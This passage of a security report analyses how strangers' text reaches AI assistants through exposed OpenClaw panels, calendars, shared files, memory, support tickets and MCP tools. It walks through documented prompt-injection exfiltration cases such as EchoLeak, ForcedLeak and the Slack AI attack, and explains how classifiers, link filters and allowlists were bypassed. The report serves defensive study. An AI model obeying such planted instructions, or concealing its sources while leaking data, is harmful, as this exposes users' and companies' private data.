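The developers have since changed how the program treats proxied connections. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, the program no longer counts a connection as local if it carries proxy headers and comes from an address that the operator has not listed as a trusted proxy. If authentication is switched off, the program rejects such a connection. The developers had already removed the option to run without authentication in the first release under the name OpenClaw, but Cruz found that people kept installing the older Moltbot versions, which still had that option.

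This fix is sound because an owner who forgets to configure the proxy now gets an error, whereas the old version let strangers in. But it still depends on how the proxy handles headers. A proxy that adds none would presumably still look like a local user. If the proxy passes along headers written by the visitor, the visitor can supply a false address, so according to the documentation, operators should have the proxy overwrite them.

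A later flaw came from a mode in which the proxy handles the login and sends OpenClaw the user's identity in a header. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that operators with a proxy on the same machine had to list 127.0.0.1 as trusted. Any other program on the machine could then send the same header and pass as a logged-in user. From version 2026.5.18, OpenClaw refuses such connections unless the operator explicitly allows them. As in the original failure, which let outsiders pass as local users, OpenClaw was inferring identity from an address that several parties shared.

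Keeping a tool on localhost without a proxy does not fully protect it, because the owner's web browser runs on the same machine and executes code from every site the owner visits. MITRE describes a one-click attack that a researcher demonstrated on 1 February 2026. When the victim clicked a link, a script on the page opened the victim's control panel in the background and pointed it at the researcher's server. The panel accepted the new address without checking it and sent its access token there. The script then used the token to log in to OpenClaw on localhost through the victim's browser, so the attack needed no direct connection from the internet to OpenClaw. Once logged in, the script turned off the prompts that ask the owner to approve commands, moved the agent's commands out of their sandbox and ran code on the machine.

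### How many OpenClaw installations were reachable?

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances from early 2026 range from 635 to more than 250,000. The lowest comes from Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026), and the highest comes from a public watchboard described in AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*. The counts from Censys's *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Cruz's scans for Bitsight, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* fall in between. Two months later, the small security blog CyberDesserts searched Censys's data again for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

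| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | 26–28 January | 635 | Control panels reachable over the web |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages bearing the control panel's title |
| Cruz | 27 January–8 February | Over 30,000 | All distinct installations seen in daily scans of the default port |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Over 40,000 | Installations found in the first 24 hours of scanning |
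| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Hosts that Censys labelled as OpenClaw, with recent scan times |
| AI Insight Log | Undated | 250,586 | Entries on a watchboard |

Much of the difference between the counts reflects growth. Censys recorded a rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and Cruz's daily scans showed a 177% increase between 27 and 28 January. Modat's count of 635 and Censys's count of 21,639 are only a few days apart, but both could be right.

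The counts also use different units. Cruz's total includes every installation that appeared on any day, even if it was shut down the next morning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, which is close to Cruz's total. The watchboard records whether each entry is active, so its 250,586 entries probably include many that have gone offline. The better-documented counts suggest that between 20,000 and 30,000 addresses had a reachable OpenClaw panel in early February.

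It is less clear whether the number later fell, and the evidence for a large fall is weak. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure dropped by about 53% after the publicity, but it compares its March figure with a February count of 135,000 that it attributes to SecurityScorecard, and the two numbers come from different organisations with different scanners. Censys's own counts rose from 21,639 in January to 63,070 in March, although the two searches used different criteria.

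None of these totals measures how many panels a stranger could enter. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* observes that people use "exposed" for several conditions, the mildest of which is being reachable at a public address. Censys found that most of the panels it saw still required a token. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of installations as vulnerable to an attack that runs code on the machine, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% were vulnerable in some way. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a news article for the claim that 63% of installations "lack authentication". If this is the same 63%, its meaning changed between sources, and it should not be used to measure how many installations lack passwords.

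### What scans cannot show

A scan shows that a machine answered and what it sent back, but not whether its owner wanted strangers to connect. Some MCP servers are public on purpose, and Zhou and colleagues found a customer database that looked much like the demonstrations around it until they queried it. Researchers often cannot check systems this way. Cruz, for example, did not try to enter any installation that Bitsight did not own.

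Some of the machines in the totals are decoys, though nobody knows how many. Security teams set up honeypots, fake systems that record how attackers behave, and a good one looks real to a scanner. Modat identified one among its 635 panels because it had 25 open ports. Cruz quotes a team that placed a honeypot on OpenClaw's usual port and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried to manipulate the language model, while the more skilled ones attacked the gateway software directly.

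Scans provide even less evidence about harm. SecurityScorecard linked 549 OpenClaw installations to earlier breach activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But cloud companies reassign addresses between customers, and a machine can run many programs besides OpenClaw, so the link does not establish that anyone broke in through the agent. O'Reilly proved that a stranger could read the credentials on certain panels, but a scan cannot show whether an attacker had already read them.

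Scans also miss some installations. Many owners reportedly reach OpenClaw through a tunnel run by Cloudflare, and Censys knows of no reliable figure for how many. An owner who moves the panel back to localhost also drops out of the next count, but CyberDesserts points out that the agent keeps all its permissions and still reads whatever mailboxes and web pages its owner has connected.

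## How do new integrations and features change who can write to an assistant?

An assistant on a well-protected machine can still take in strangers' text, because it reads services that other people write to. For example, many calendars accept invitations from anyone who knows the owner's address, so connecting an assistant to a calendar lets all of those people put text in front of the model. The employee who connects it usually thinks about what the assistant will be able to look up, not about who can write to it. The gradual build-up of features, which developers often call "feature creep", can therefore change who writes an assistant's input.

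*The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, a guide from PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, lists what outsiders can write in each of several common services. Four of its examples are below.

| Source | Private material in it | Outsiders who can write to it | What an assistant may do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Agendas, attendees, attached documents | Anyone who sends an invitation | Create and cancel events, answer invitations |
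| File storage | Financial models, customer data, board papers | People who share files or comment from outside | Create, edit and export files |
| Workplace chat | Internal channels, direct messages | Members of other organisations in shared channels | Send, edit and delete messages |
| Wiki | Planning documents, meeting notes | Guest contributors, authors of imported web pages | Create and move pages |

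These routes all work as intended. A company invites guests to its wiki because it wants them to write there. Human readers usually notice that a page came from a supplier, and would find it odd to see orders addressed to them in it. A model is much less reliable at tracking where text came from, as Ye and colleagues showed in their measurements of role markers.

### Slack AI, August 2024

In February 2024, Salesforce launched Slack AI, which searches messages and summarises discussions in its workplace messaging service, Slack (Salesforce, 2024). When someone asks a question, Slack AI searches the messages that person may read and passes the relevant ones to a language model. The search covers the person's private channels and every public channel in the company's workspace, including those they have never joined. Slack promises on its help page that answers will never contain messages or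 files the person cannot access.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could steal data without breaking that promise. In the demonstration, an employee had saved an API key, a secret code that programs use to log in to a service, in a private channel. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but no access to that channel, so they created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the employee asked Slack AI for the key, its search found both messages and put them into the same input. The model followed the attacker's instruction and displayed a false error message with a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker's server.

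Slack's permission checks had worked, since the employee was entitled to read both messages. The attacker never read the private channel and didn't need to know what was in it. The theft was hard to trace because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, which produced an ordinary phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel.

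On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files as well as messages. According to Slack's help page, the change covered most file types except images and spreadsheets, and it was on by default, although administrators could restrict it. Until then, an attacker had needed an account in the workspace. PromptArmor argued that an attacker might no longer need one, because an employee could download a PDF containing hidden instructions and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change, so it had not tested this attack, but it called the prediction highly likely to be correct. Even without a test, the change clearly expanded the group of people who could write to the assistant from account holders to also include whoever wrote the documents they uploaded.

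Slack asked for more information over the next two days. On 19 August it replied that the evidence was insufficient because all members of a workspace can search and view messages in public channels, adding, "This is intended behavior." This was true, but PromptArmor's complaint was about what the attacker's message could make the assistant do, not who could read it. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, found the attack "a little hard to follow", which may partly explain the misunderstanding.

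PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said that someone with an existing account in the same workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The statement did not explain the patch or mention uploaded files, so customers could not tell from it whether Slack had also addressed attacks through those files.

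### Notion and ChatGPT, September 2025

Notion, a service for shared documents and databases, released version 3.0 with AI agents on 18 September 2025. The next day, Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* described an attack found by Abi Raghuram, which used a PDF with white text on a white background. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak*, the file looked like a customer feedback report and its hidden text resembled an internal work instruction. The agent read a confidential list of clients, put their names, companies and revenue figures into a web address on the attacker's server, and opened that address with its web search tool.

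People had been exchanging PDFs with hidden text long before Notion 3.0. Such a file could make the agent use web search to send data out, although most users would probably think of search as a way to read. Notion later released a security update. On its page about prompt injection, Notion now lists abuse of the search tool as a possible attack and says that the risk grows when agents can read outsiders' content, use private information and connect to external sources.

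A new ChatGPT feature let outsiders write to the assistant through a user's calendar. On 10 September 2025, OpenAI added full support for MCP tools, which let ChatGPT read a user's email and calendar, among other services. Two days later, Eito Miyamura, founder of EdisonWatch, posted a demonstration of an attack, which is reproduced in 3DTested's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails*. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker sent a calendar invitation containing instructions for ChatGPT to search the victim's inbox and email what it found to the attacker. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, and the victim did not have to accept the invitation.

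Both demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. The ChatGPT feature also had a limited audience. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes the mode that provides MCP support as a beta feature for developers who know how to configure tools safely. OpenAI has aimed its ready-made connectors at a wider public. Its *More ways to work with your team* announces email and calendar connectors and says that ChatGPT now determines when to use connectors without being told. This is convenient, but users may not know in advance whose text ChatGPT will use to answer a question.

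### Counting the paths

Suppose an assistant reads three sources that outsiders can write to: calendar invitations, shared files, and a chat channel that the company shares with a supplier. It can also take four actions: send a message, edit a shared document, invite people to an event, and display an image. Text from any source can influence any action, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 paths from an outsider to an action. If a security team reviews each source and each action separately, all seven reviews can correctly find nothing wrong.

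The company then connects a wiki that guests can edit. The team does an eighth review, but the assistant gains four paths, one for each action it can take, for a total of 16. With *s* sources and *a* actions, there are *s* × *a* paths, so a new source adds *a* paths and a new action adds *s*. Some features add both a source and an action. Web search brings in text from any web page, and its requests can carry data out. If the company had added web search instead of the wiki, the assistant would have had four sources and five actions, or 20 paths.

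The count measures how much there is to check, and many paths will turn out to be harmless. For example, an attacker gains little by adding an event that only the victim can see. A reviewer also has to ask what private data each path could carry, and the answer can change when the company connects a source that no outsider can write to. PromptArmor's guide describes an assistant that reads and answers customers' support tickets. Its owner then connects Confluence, a wiki that in this case holds only internal articles. A reviewer looking for untrusted input would approve the wiki because outsiders cannot write to it. But a customer's ticket can now make the assistant fetch an internal article and send it back as the reply.

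Watching individual actions has the same weakness as reviewing individual integrations. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that when data is stolen through a series of tool calls, each step looks legitimate and only the flow of data between steps reveals the theft. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists the same pattern among developers' recurring mistakes. Developers let output from a tool that reads email or web pages pass into a tool that sends or exports data, without trimming the data or restricting where it can go.

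Some actions are also easy to miss because of how a product presents them. When an assistant displays an image, for example, the request that loads the image can leak data. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how this affected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after an update had added more than 90 plugins and features for everyday tasks. Without a click from the user, one malicious email could make Codex leak the other emails it was reviewing. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published its account a month later. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-14898* describes the same kind of flaw in the Codex app for Mac and reports no known attacks that used it.

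Administrators can make the same mistake when they switch a feature off. Rovo is an AI agent that works across Atlassian's software products. In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, PromptArmor found that the setting for disabling web search removed the search but left the tool that opens the results. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still make Rovo open a web address containing text from confidential documents. PromptArmor says it reported this on 23 May and published after more than two months without a fix.

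Restrictions on a single action can fail too. ChatGPT would open only web addresses that it had received in full, which stopped it from adding stolen data to the end of one. According to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data*, the security company Radware got around this by supplying a separate address for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT then leaked the data one letter at a time by opening the matching addresses. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025, about three months after Radware reported it.

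### MCP and the user's choice of tools

When a company builds connectors into its own product, it could in principle check every combination of source and action. MCP makes this much harder because the user chooses which servers to combine, and no single developer sees the full set. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI application keeps a separate connection to each MCP server, and that a user can add a server by registering it with the application. The paper cites a count of more than 16,000 public servers by August 2025, most of them made by volunteers and small developers, with no standard process for vetting them.

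Even thorough vetting would miss most of the dangerous combinations if it checked servers one at a time. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers for tools that read outside content, reach private data or send data over the network. It found at least one such tool in 370 servers (27.2%), but only two servers had all three abilities. A reviewer applying Willison's trifecta test to each server would therefore reject those two and approve the other 368, any of which could add a missing ability for a user whose other servers already had the rest.

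*Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrates such a combination with a malicious weather server and a legitimate banking server. The weather server cannot query the bank, but it can send the assistant instructions to do so. A legitimate weather server could cause the same problem if it passed along an outsider's text. The paper notes that users had no ready way to set boundaries between servers. Its claim that each new server "exponentially expands the attack surface" overstates the growth in paths. If every server adds one source and one action, ten servers make 100 paths and an eleventh raises the total to 121.

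Some applications ask the user to approve each tool call, which the MCP documentation recommends but does not require. The user has the same difficulty as the reviewer, because a request to look up a bank balance seems reasonable on its own. Companies have somewhat more control. In ChatGPT's business workspaces, only owners and administrators can add custom MCP apps, according to OpenAI's whitepaper, and each employee must then link an account. This keeps out tools that nobody has examined. But the controls that PromptArmor lists for the main business assistants apply to one connector or tool at a time, so an administrator has to assess combinations separately.

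Those combinations can change after approval. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In those six weeks, 931 of them (37%) changed, and connectors that were already live gained 1,686 tools. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and its tools that could write increased from 3 to 10. PromptArmor sells a service that watches for such changes, and its headline figure includes many minor edits. Only 21 connectors, fewer than 1%, went from read-only to being able to create, edit or delete content. But for customers using one of those 21, a source that had passed review as read-only could now also take actions, which opened a new path to those actions from every other source.

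Rereading a connector's public description would not reliably catch this. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, for 89 days as it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 entries. Within 30 days, the entries for about 12% of servers had changed, but the descriptions had changed for only about 3%. The registry does not record which tools a server offers, so a server can gain a tool while its entry stays the same.

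### Memory as a delayed route

An outsider's text can also affect a later task, because many assistants keep notes from one conversation to use in others, such as a user's preferences or the steps that solved a problem. If the text gets into those notes, it can take effect weeks later, when the assistant is using another feature and the original page or file is no longer in its input. In the path count, memory is therefore a source, and the people who could write to it include everyone who could write to any source the assistant has ever read.

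The origin of a text can become unclear even within one long session. When a session nears the limit of what the model can read, the software asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. Text from a web page or file that was first marked as a tool result could therefore return marked as the user's.

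Fei and colleagues tested how this affected a safeguard that reads the user's request and decides which actions to permit. In one test, the user had named the account that should receive the rent, and an attacker's notice listed a different account as plain information. The safeguard never permitted payment to the attacker's account when it worked from the user's own words, but when it worked from the summary, it did so in 91% of cases with one model writing the rules and in 59% with another.

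Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways for an outsider's text to get into agent memory that lasts between sessions. The text can tell the agent to remember something. It can look like the kind of fact that the agent has standing instructions to keep. It can survive compaction, for instance because the attacker has repeated it until it seems important. Or the agent can save a completed task as a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker planted.

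The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They first checked whether the planted content had reached the agent's memory. If it had, they opened a new session, asked a question about a related subject, and checked whether the content affected the response.

| Agent | Planted content reached memory | Stored content affected a later session | Both steps succeeded |
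|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | About 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | About 43% |

The last column shows the product of the two rates, averaged across attack types. Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap comes from their design. Hermes saves information more readily and copies its memory into the system instructions at the start of every session, which puts an outsider's text where the developer's instructions belong. OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the behaviors that make an agent's memory useful over long tasks also make it easier to poison.

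These rates are a rough guide to what would happen in practice, because the researchers tested only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and chose follow-up questions that related to the planted content. They also placed email, chat and web content directly in the agent's input with a label identifying it as untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool. Still, the weakness extends beyond these two agents. Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) ran 155 longer scenarios on five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* and found that all five were open to poisoning, though the effects varied considerably.

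Of the four prompt-injection filters that Dash and colleagues tested without retraining, the best detected 84% of attacks that contained recognisable commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary information, such as a network guide that gave a false address for re-entering a password. A filter cannot detect that the address is false without having the correct one. Commercial products have had memory flaws too. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported a chain of flaws in Microsoft's assistant that combined malicious links with lasting changes to its memory. Microsoft has patched the flaws.

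Memory can also defeat the precaution of keeping web browsing and email in separate sessions. A cautious user might browse the web in one session with email disconnected, then handle email in another with web access off, so that neither session meets all three conditions of the trifecta. But if the sessions share a memory, an instruction from a web page can remain there until the assistant has access to the mailbox. Similarly, an administrator who disconnects a source after an incident stops new text from arriving, but anything the assistant saved from that source remains. The saved text may be difficult to find because, according to Dash and colleagues, current agents have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

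## Why are shared inboxes, support queues and issue trackers a common way in?

Shared inboxes, sales forms, support queues and issue trackers (where people report software faults) take in text from people the company does not know, as the support address does in the email summariser example. *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, a PromptRiskDB entry copied from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups email, shared drives and service desks as one kind of entry point.

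Once the text arrives, staff treat it as internal work. A complaint becomes a ticket with a number, a priority and an employee responsible for it, and it sits in the same system as tickets written by colleagues. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) observes that most organisations assume a clear boundary between outsiders who submit requests and staff who handle them with privileged access. That assumption is reasonable while staff read the tickets themselves, but it fails when they ask an AI assistant to read them.

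### From an outsider's message to an employee's access

An attack begins when an outsider sends text containing instructions through a public form or address, and the company's software stores it. Later, an employee asks an assistant a question that leads it to read the stored text. The assistant follows the instructions using the employee's access. The outsider never logs in to the assistant, and every permission check can work correctly.

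According to PromptRiskDB, planted text can remain in a company's systems for a long time and affect several employees and AI tools. The company's own software may also copy it to places the outsider could not have reached. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a page of his blog, includes an August 2025 demonstration by the security company Zenity. Many companies set Zendesk, a customer-service product, to turn incoming emails into tickets in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker. Zenity showed that if a developer asked the coding tool Cursor to look into a ticket planted this way, Cursor would sometimes find a secret login token in the developer's files and send it to the researchers' server. The developer may not know that a stranger wrote the ticket, because it appears in the team's own tracker.

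Some companies let an AI agent handle incoming messages without an employee. In June 2025, Zenity built a customer-service agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one from the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent watched an inbox and forwarded each customer's request to a suitable consultant. By writing to the inbox, Zenity's researchers learned which tools and data the agent had, then made it email them private customer records. Microsoft fixed the problem, but differently worded messages might still work, according to PromptRiskDB.

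### Leaks through the assistant's answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats, and internal websites, then passes the relevant material to a language model. Only employees can query it, but anyone can email them. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak an employee's data. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked.

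Copilot first had to retrieve the email, so the researchers wrote a long message with sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the same instructions in each section. Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. The instructions were to take the most sensitive information Copilot could see and put it in the address of an image, so the information leaked as soon as the employee's browser displayed the answer. People call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to click anything or even open the email, but they do have to ask Copilot a question.

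Microsoft had three safeguards against this kind of attack, and the researchers got past all of them:

- A classifier was supposed to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the email resembled ordinary office correspondence.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed an alternative notation.
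- The Copilot web page could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and offered a service that fetches other web addresses on request, so the browser sent the data to Teams, and Teams passed it on.

The email also asked its recipient not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. As in the Slack AI attack, the employee had little chance of tracing the leak.

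*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, without customers having to do anything. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Using these options addresses the entry point directly, but it makes Copilot less useful to employees with questions about customers or suppliers.

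ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, allowed a similar theft through a sales form. Agentforce is a platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns what visitors enter in a form on a company's public website into a "lead", a record of a possible customer. The security company Noma put instructions in such a form. When an employee asked the agent about that lead, it looked up other leads' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image.

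Salesforce also loaded images only from approved addresses, but one domain on its list had expired. Noma registered the domain and received the data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma alerted Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and that the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.4, affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Salesforce corrected the list and told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that it had also released patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. A newer product, Agentforce Coworker, removes web addresses by default unless an administrator has marked them as trusted, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*.

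The email program Superhuman had the same weakness in January 2026. Its list of approved addresses included a Google domain that hosts online forms, where anyone can create a form. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly. A list of approved addresses protects data only if outsiders cannot use any service on it to receive or forward information. This can change when a domain expires or a service gains a feature.

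About a year after ForcedLeak, researchers again found that they could get data out of Agentforce through a planted lead. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that a set of weaknesses called SalesBleed exposed customer records through prompt injection and leaked them through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up a website's numerical address before connecting to it. The lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so if the name contains stolen data, the owner receives it even if no page loads. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, links the findings to Zenity and says that the outsider's instruction stayed in Salesforce until an employee asked the AI to process the record.

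Salesforce's earlier patches restricted where agents could send output, but controls on links and images do not necessarily cover name lookups. As long as outsiders' text reaches the agent, an attacker needs to find only one channel that the vendor missed. Microsoft seems to have a similar problem with Copilot. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more zero-click methods, collectively named ReLeak.

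### Leaks through the ticket itself

An attacker who submits a support ticket may not need a hidden channel to get data out, because they can usually read the assistant's replies. This completes Willison's trifecta even if the assistant can't open a web page or display an image.

In June 2025, Waizel and colleagues at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for handling support requests. A month earlier, Atlassian had released an MCP server that lets AI assistants read and act on its customers' data. An outsider submitted a malicious ticket, and a support engineer used Anthropic's Claude to process it through the MCP server. The model collected internal data that the engineer could access and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. MITRE's catalogue classes the case as an exercise, so it is not evidence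 of real attacks. But the researchers found that an ordinary web search turns up many companies' support portals, so attackers could easily find targets.

Waizel and colleagues also describe a scenario they did not test. An attacker takes over a supplier's email account and submits a feature request with hidden instructions in it. When a product manager uses an AI assistant to reply, the assistant follows the instructions and adds a comment to every open Jira issue, linking to a fake internal page. The next day, another employee clicks the link and downloads malware. That employee need not use an AI assistant, and has little reason to suspect a comment from a colleague's account.

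The other case involves Supabase, a company that hosts databases for app developers. The security company General Analysis set up a support system where customers sent messages through a web app. Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* explains that the database used row-level security, rules that set which records each person can access. A developer used Cursor, connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server, to read the support messages. Instructions in one message made Cursor fetch private data from elsewhere in the database and write it into the ticket, where the attacker could see it.

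Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that row-level security remained in force, but acknowledges that the MCP server ran with higher privileges. The rules that confined customers and support staff therefore did little to confine Cursor. The damage a support message could do depends on the access of the most privileged person whose assistant might read it, who may be a developer fixing a bug rather than anyone on the support team.

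Supabase says that no customer has reported a data leak through MCP. It tried wrapping query results in warnings against following instructions in the data, and tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool. It also experimented with classifiers for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase says its documentation now recommends read-only mode by default. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack, because Cursor could not have written the stolen data into the ticket. It would not stop a leak through another tool the developer had connected, and Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode.

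| Case (all 2025) | Entry point | Access used | How the data left | Found by | Used in an attack? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | An employee's mail, files and chats | Image address in the answer | Aim Security | No, according to Microsoft | Microsoft changed the service |
| ForcedLeak | Public sales form | Customer records | Image address in the answer | Noma Security | None reported | Corrected list of approved addresses, block on untrusted ones |
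| Jira demonstration | Support ticket | A support engineer's access | Text added to the ticket | Cato Networks | Demonstration only | Advice to customers |
| Supabase | Support message | A developer's database connection | Text added to the ticket | General Analysis | No reported customer leak | Read-only setting, warnings around data, advice to customers |

Researchers found all four flaws, and no customer is known to have lost data through them. The severity scores describe what an attacker could have done. But *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for the method. A public issue tracker also played a part in the 2026 compromise of the coding tool Cline.

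Microsoft and Salesforce run their assistants themselves, so they could fix them for every customer at once. The other two fixes depend largely on each customer choosing safer settings. Most of the fixes restrict what the assistant can send or write after it has read the outsider's text, which makes sense because a company cannot close its support queue to strangers.

### Can an employee catch the attack by approving each action?

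Vendors often recommend that a person approve an assistant's actions before it takes them. In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that Agentforce would ask for confirmation before standard actions such as adding a comment to a case, cancelling an order or resetting a password. Confirmation before commenting could interrupt an attack like the one on Jira. It would not have stopped EchoLeak or ForcedLeak, where data leaked when the answer to an employee's question appeared on screen. Neither assistant had to send a message or change a record, so the employee would have had nothing to approve.

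Even when an approval request appears, the employee may not have seen the text that prompted it. An email program displays a formatted message, while the model may receive all the text in the file, including words in white on a white background or in a tiny font. An attack called ShadowLeak put visually hidden instructions in an email to a user who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. The researchers reported that it worked every time in controlled tests. The request that carried the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its employees' computers could have missed it.

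Other attacks rely on text that people can't see or interpret. Researchers at Brave, which makes a web browser, put instructions in an image in colours too faint for people to see, and an AI browser called Comet followed them when a user asked about a screenshot. In Zenity's attack on Cursor, the instructions were visible in the ticket but encoded to look like part of an error report, and the model decoded them.

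An employee who opens the original message before approving an action may therefore see an ordinary complaint and approve with more confidence. Software could convert each message to plain text and show the employee exactly what the model received. This would reveal white-on-white text, but few people would decode an error report to check it. It would not have helped with EchoLeak either, because the employee never had to open the email, which was written in readable English.

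Showing the employee exactly what the assistant is about to do is more useful. In the Jira case, an engineer who saw the full text of the proposed comment would have a good chance of noticing the internal data in it. Supabase recommends keeping manual approval on, but warns that users get tired of approving requests and that an attacker may put the important part off screen. For example, a proposed comment could begin with a normal greeting and contain the stolen data much further down.

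Approval requests are hardest to judge when the employee asked for the action. Qu and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. An instruction planted in a log file makes the agent add secret settings to the report. The developer expects an email to that teammate, so the approval request looks right unless the developer reads the whole report. Support staff face this all day, because most of their work is replying to people who asked for a reply. Approval probably works best for actions that are rare and obviously wrong when nobody asked for them, such as an unexpected password reset.

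### Who is responsible for the connection?

After Cato's demonstration, Atlassian published a note calling the use of MCP clients, the programs that connect assistants to its products, a "customer-elected action". It advised customers to assess the risks, give the AI only the access it needs, require approval for changes, check the source of every tool and keep logs. Cursor's developers gave Zenity a similar answer, calling the problem a known issue and recommending that users review each MCP server and connect only those that access trusted content.

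This view has some merit. The maker of a general-purpose assistant does not know who can write to a particular company's tickets or what its employees can access, and only the company can decide whether a support engineer's assistant needs permission to edit tickets. But as Willison points out, Cursor's advice is hard to follow because outsiders have so many ways to get text in front of a model. A developer would have to avoid Jira entirely if support emails fed into it, and another department may control the rule that copies them there.

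Customers had even less control over EchoLeak. Ravia says that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or change in user behaviour could have prevented it. Customers had more control in the Jira case, because they could have refused to connect an assistant. But Atlassian makes both the portal where outsiders submit tickets and the MCP server through which assistants read them, so it is better placed than its customers to mark which tickets came from outside and to limit what an assistant may do after reading one.

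Supabase accepted more of the responsibility. The post's author first wanted to dispute General Analysis's setup because no security team would have approved it, but then recognised that many people now build and launch software alone, without a security team or a separate database for testing. Supabase also admitted in the post that its guardrails were not enough. Its firmest advice is never to connect an AI agent directly to production data, the live data of an app in use.

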